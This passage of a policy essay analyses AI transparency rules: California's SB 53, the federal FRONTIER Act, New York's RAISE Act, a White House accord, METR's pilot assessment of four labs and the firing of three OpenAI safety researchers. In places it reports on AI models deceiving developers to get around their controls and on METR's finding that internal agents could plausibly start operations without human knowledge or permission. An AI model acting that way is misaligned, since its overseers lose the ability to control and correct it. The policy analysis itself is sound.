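The law also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a developer has to report misbehaviour only if the model deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it involved deception of this kind. A law meant to give early warning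 should cover near misses more clearly.

Cal OES's web page for these reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, says that mandatory reporting will give "the government and the public" timely information. The portal it links to accepts reports in confidence. If a developer reported an incident in January 2026, the public might first see it a year later, as part of an anonymous total. At the current pace, AI time horizons would have grown about tenfold by then.

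### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows much of SB 53's wording but is stricter in several ways. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
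|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Does losing control of a model count if nobody is hurt? | Usually not | Yes |
| Outside audit | None, after lawmakers dropped a plan to require audits from 2030 | Every year, with a redacted report for the public |
| Who holds the text behind a redaction? | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Confidential summaries, about every three months | The same |
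| First annual summary of incidents | From January 2027 | By January 2028 |

Giving the Commerce Department the unredacted text is an improvement, because someone outside the company can then check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or only the company's reputation. But the bill keeps California's secrecy about internal use. It would also let developers redact material to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a term broad enough to cover much of the reasoning behind a safety claim.

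The largest developers would also need a licensed private organisation to assess them at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether their safeguards were adequate, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is almost the same as the vague maxim that let the firm avoid mentioning its 3% ceiling. Reasonable people can disagree about how many deaths a medical advance is worth, and the bill would leave much of that judgement to assessors and the official who licenses them. If Congress wants to delegate the question, it should at least require the assessors and the official to publish the level of risk they accept.

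LegiScan's September record, *FRONTIER Act*, listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. It would override state laws that impose new duties of transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to a summary by the bill tracker BillTrack50.

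Critics of such overrides fear that Congress will replace strong state rules with weaker ones. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Senate leaders to let states go further than Congress. In its letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the coalition complained in particular that "neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. This slightly overstates the problem, since outside evaluators have published a few findings about such models.

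### Other rules and proposals

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers and issue annual reports. Alex Bores sponsored the act in the state assembly, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

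The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each of their riskiest models, including why they consider the risk acceptable. These documents cover more of what passes the test than SB 53 does. But developers have to publish summaries of them only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Under that standard, European voters' need to know how much risk a company accepts doesn't justify publication unless publication would also make the model safer.

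Two other proposals in Congress treat disclosure more as consumer protection. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of March 2026 would have the Federal Trade Commission set requirements for the information companies give consumers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In September, four senators from both parties prepared a bill under which the commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In an earlier letter (Office of Senator Britt), the same senators had compared the reports developers publish about their models to nutrition labels.

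A nutrition label helps someone decide what to eat, so the comparison fits the autonomy ground. That ground would justify telling users about a chatbot's error rate, but not telling them about a model they can't use. The senators also wrote that these reports help governments make informed decisions, which could be a reason to disclose information about internal models. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse when this Congress ends.

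The October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to disclose how they use AI internally to develop new models, and would give the federal government a closer look at this work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). It is a policy group's framework and not yet law. It addresses a serious gap, but if only the executive branch gets the closer look, Congress could end up as poorly informed about companies' internal use of AI as it is about the government's own tests.

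### The accord of 29 September

The companies' latest joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each company is supposed to set up internal controls and a team to oversee them, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee review the auditor's findings.

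An independent auditor could learn much that passes the test. But none of these steps, as described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), would send the findings to the public or to Congress. The findings would go to directors, who owe their duties to the company. The accord is voluntary for now, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

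### METR's pilot

METR's assessment of four developers shows how much a voluntary process can reveal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose.

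METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them robust against serious efforts to stop them. A legislator could use that finding and could hardly have got it from tests of released models. METR argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing individual models at release. That seems right, since a company can use a model internally for months before any release.

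The companies could not veto the public report, though they could veto some of METR's earlier ones. METR also stated that, except where the report noted it, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful because it can be unfavorable, as it was in METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research.

METR acknowledged that any company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, at any point before the company approved the use of its private information. Suppose six companies join such a process and the two with the most alarming results withdraw. Readers would see a report on four fairly careful companies and assume it represented the industry. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out. A company that leaves should have to let the evaluator disclose that it left.

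The need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected METR's judgement. It resisted only fairly important redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to be so accommodating. Comparisons are particularly important because a legislator might want to know whether a problem affects every developer or just one.

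### Total research transparency

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report, thinks outsiders should ideally see far more. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she supports the AI Futures Project's idea that everyone should see roughly what any AI researcher can see. Her reasons amount to an objection to the relevance test, which depends on people being able to tell in advance which knowledge might matter. In her experience at METR, they often can't.

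METR had to show that each question was obviously connected to the risk that AI agents would misbehave. It could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese (all four companies said theirs did not), but it could not ask a company to describe its training in detail and then follow up on whatever looked odd. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

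The answers also passed through lawyers and communications staff, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A wider range of experts, once METR could talk to them, raised many considerations that the group had missed. With total transparency, those experts could have helped from the start. They could also check whether a company was keeping its promises, and researchers at rival companies would be especially good at spotting violations. Cotra adds that total transparency would make it much harder for a company to build a secret loyalty to itself into a model that a government relies on.

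She concedes that the drawbacks are very large. Companies would lose most of the value of their intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Publishing every method would also help slower developers catch up, which could leave legislatures with even less time. Without the US-China agreement that the AI Futures Project wants, total transparency could easily make the danger worse. The project's plan would at least keep model weights and customer data secret.

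Her objection is good, but meeting it doesn't require publishing everything. If auditors can read what a company's researchers read and ask open-ended questions, they can look for the unlocked doors themselves and then apply the relevance test to what they find. Cotra expects something like this to be the most we will get, and is keen on placing evaluators inside companies. METR has tried this once, when one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor the company's AI agents.

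This solution relies on a few auditors, who may share the same blind spots or grow too close to the companies. Having several competing auditors who can publish their conclusions without the company's permission would be safer. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed assessors unredacted access, and in September California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, as Lau and colleagues report. These measures would let someone outside the company discover facts that nobody had thought to ask about, without requiring total transparency.

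### Staff warnings and the OpenAI firings

A company's own staff know which questions to ask, and some of the most relevant knowledge of 2026 came from them rather than from official reports. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Lau and colleagues, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the White House accord that, to avoid delaying releases, OpenAI's leaders had rejected staff warnings about lax supervision of tests.

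A legislator choosing between voluntary commitments and mandatory audits would want to know whether a company tends to override its safety staff when a release date approaches. The existence of the staff's warnings and the managers' reasons for rejecting them therefore pass the test, even though a warning doesn't prove that anything is wrong and managers can reasonably reject some of them.

Ten days later OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was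 his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company is entitled to punish staff, including those who work on safety, for leaking material that could help an attacker or a competitor. But here the company alone decided what counted as a breach, even though the information concerned its own risks, and that is a problem for everyone. If staff think that a frank conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will learn less, even if the company was right about these three people.

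Whistleblower laws may not help much when an employee disagrees with the company's estimate of a risk. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't mention independent evaluators or state legislators. A researcher who thinks the chance of disaster is 4% when the company says 2% may also not have evidence of a specific danger or a violation. Legislators could fix this by protecting staff who share their own risk estimates with a legislative committee or an approved evaluator, as long as they follow security rules for anything that would help an attacker.
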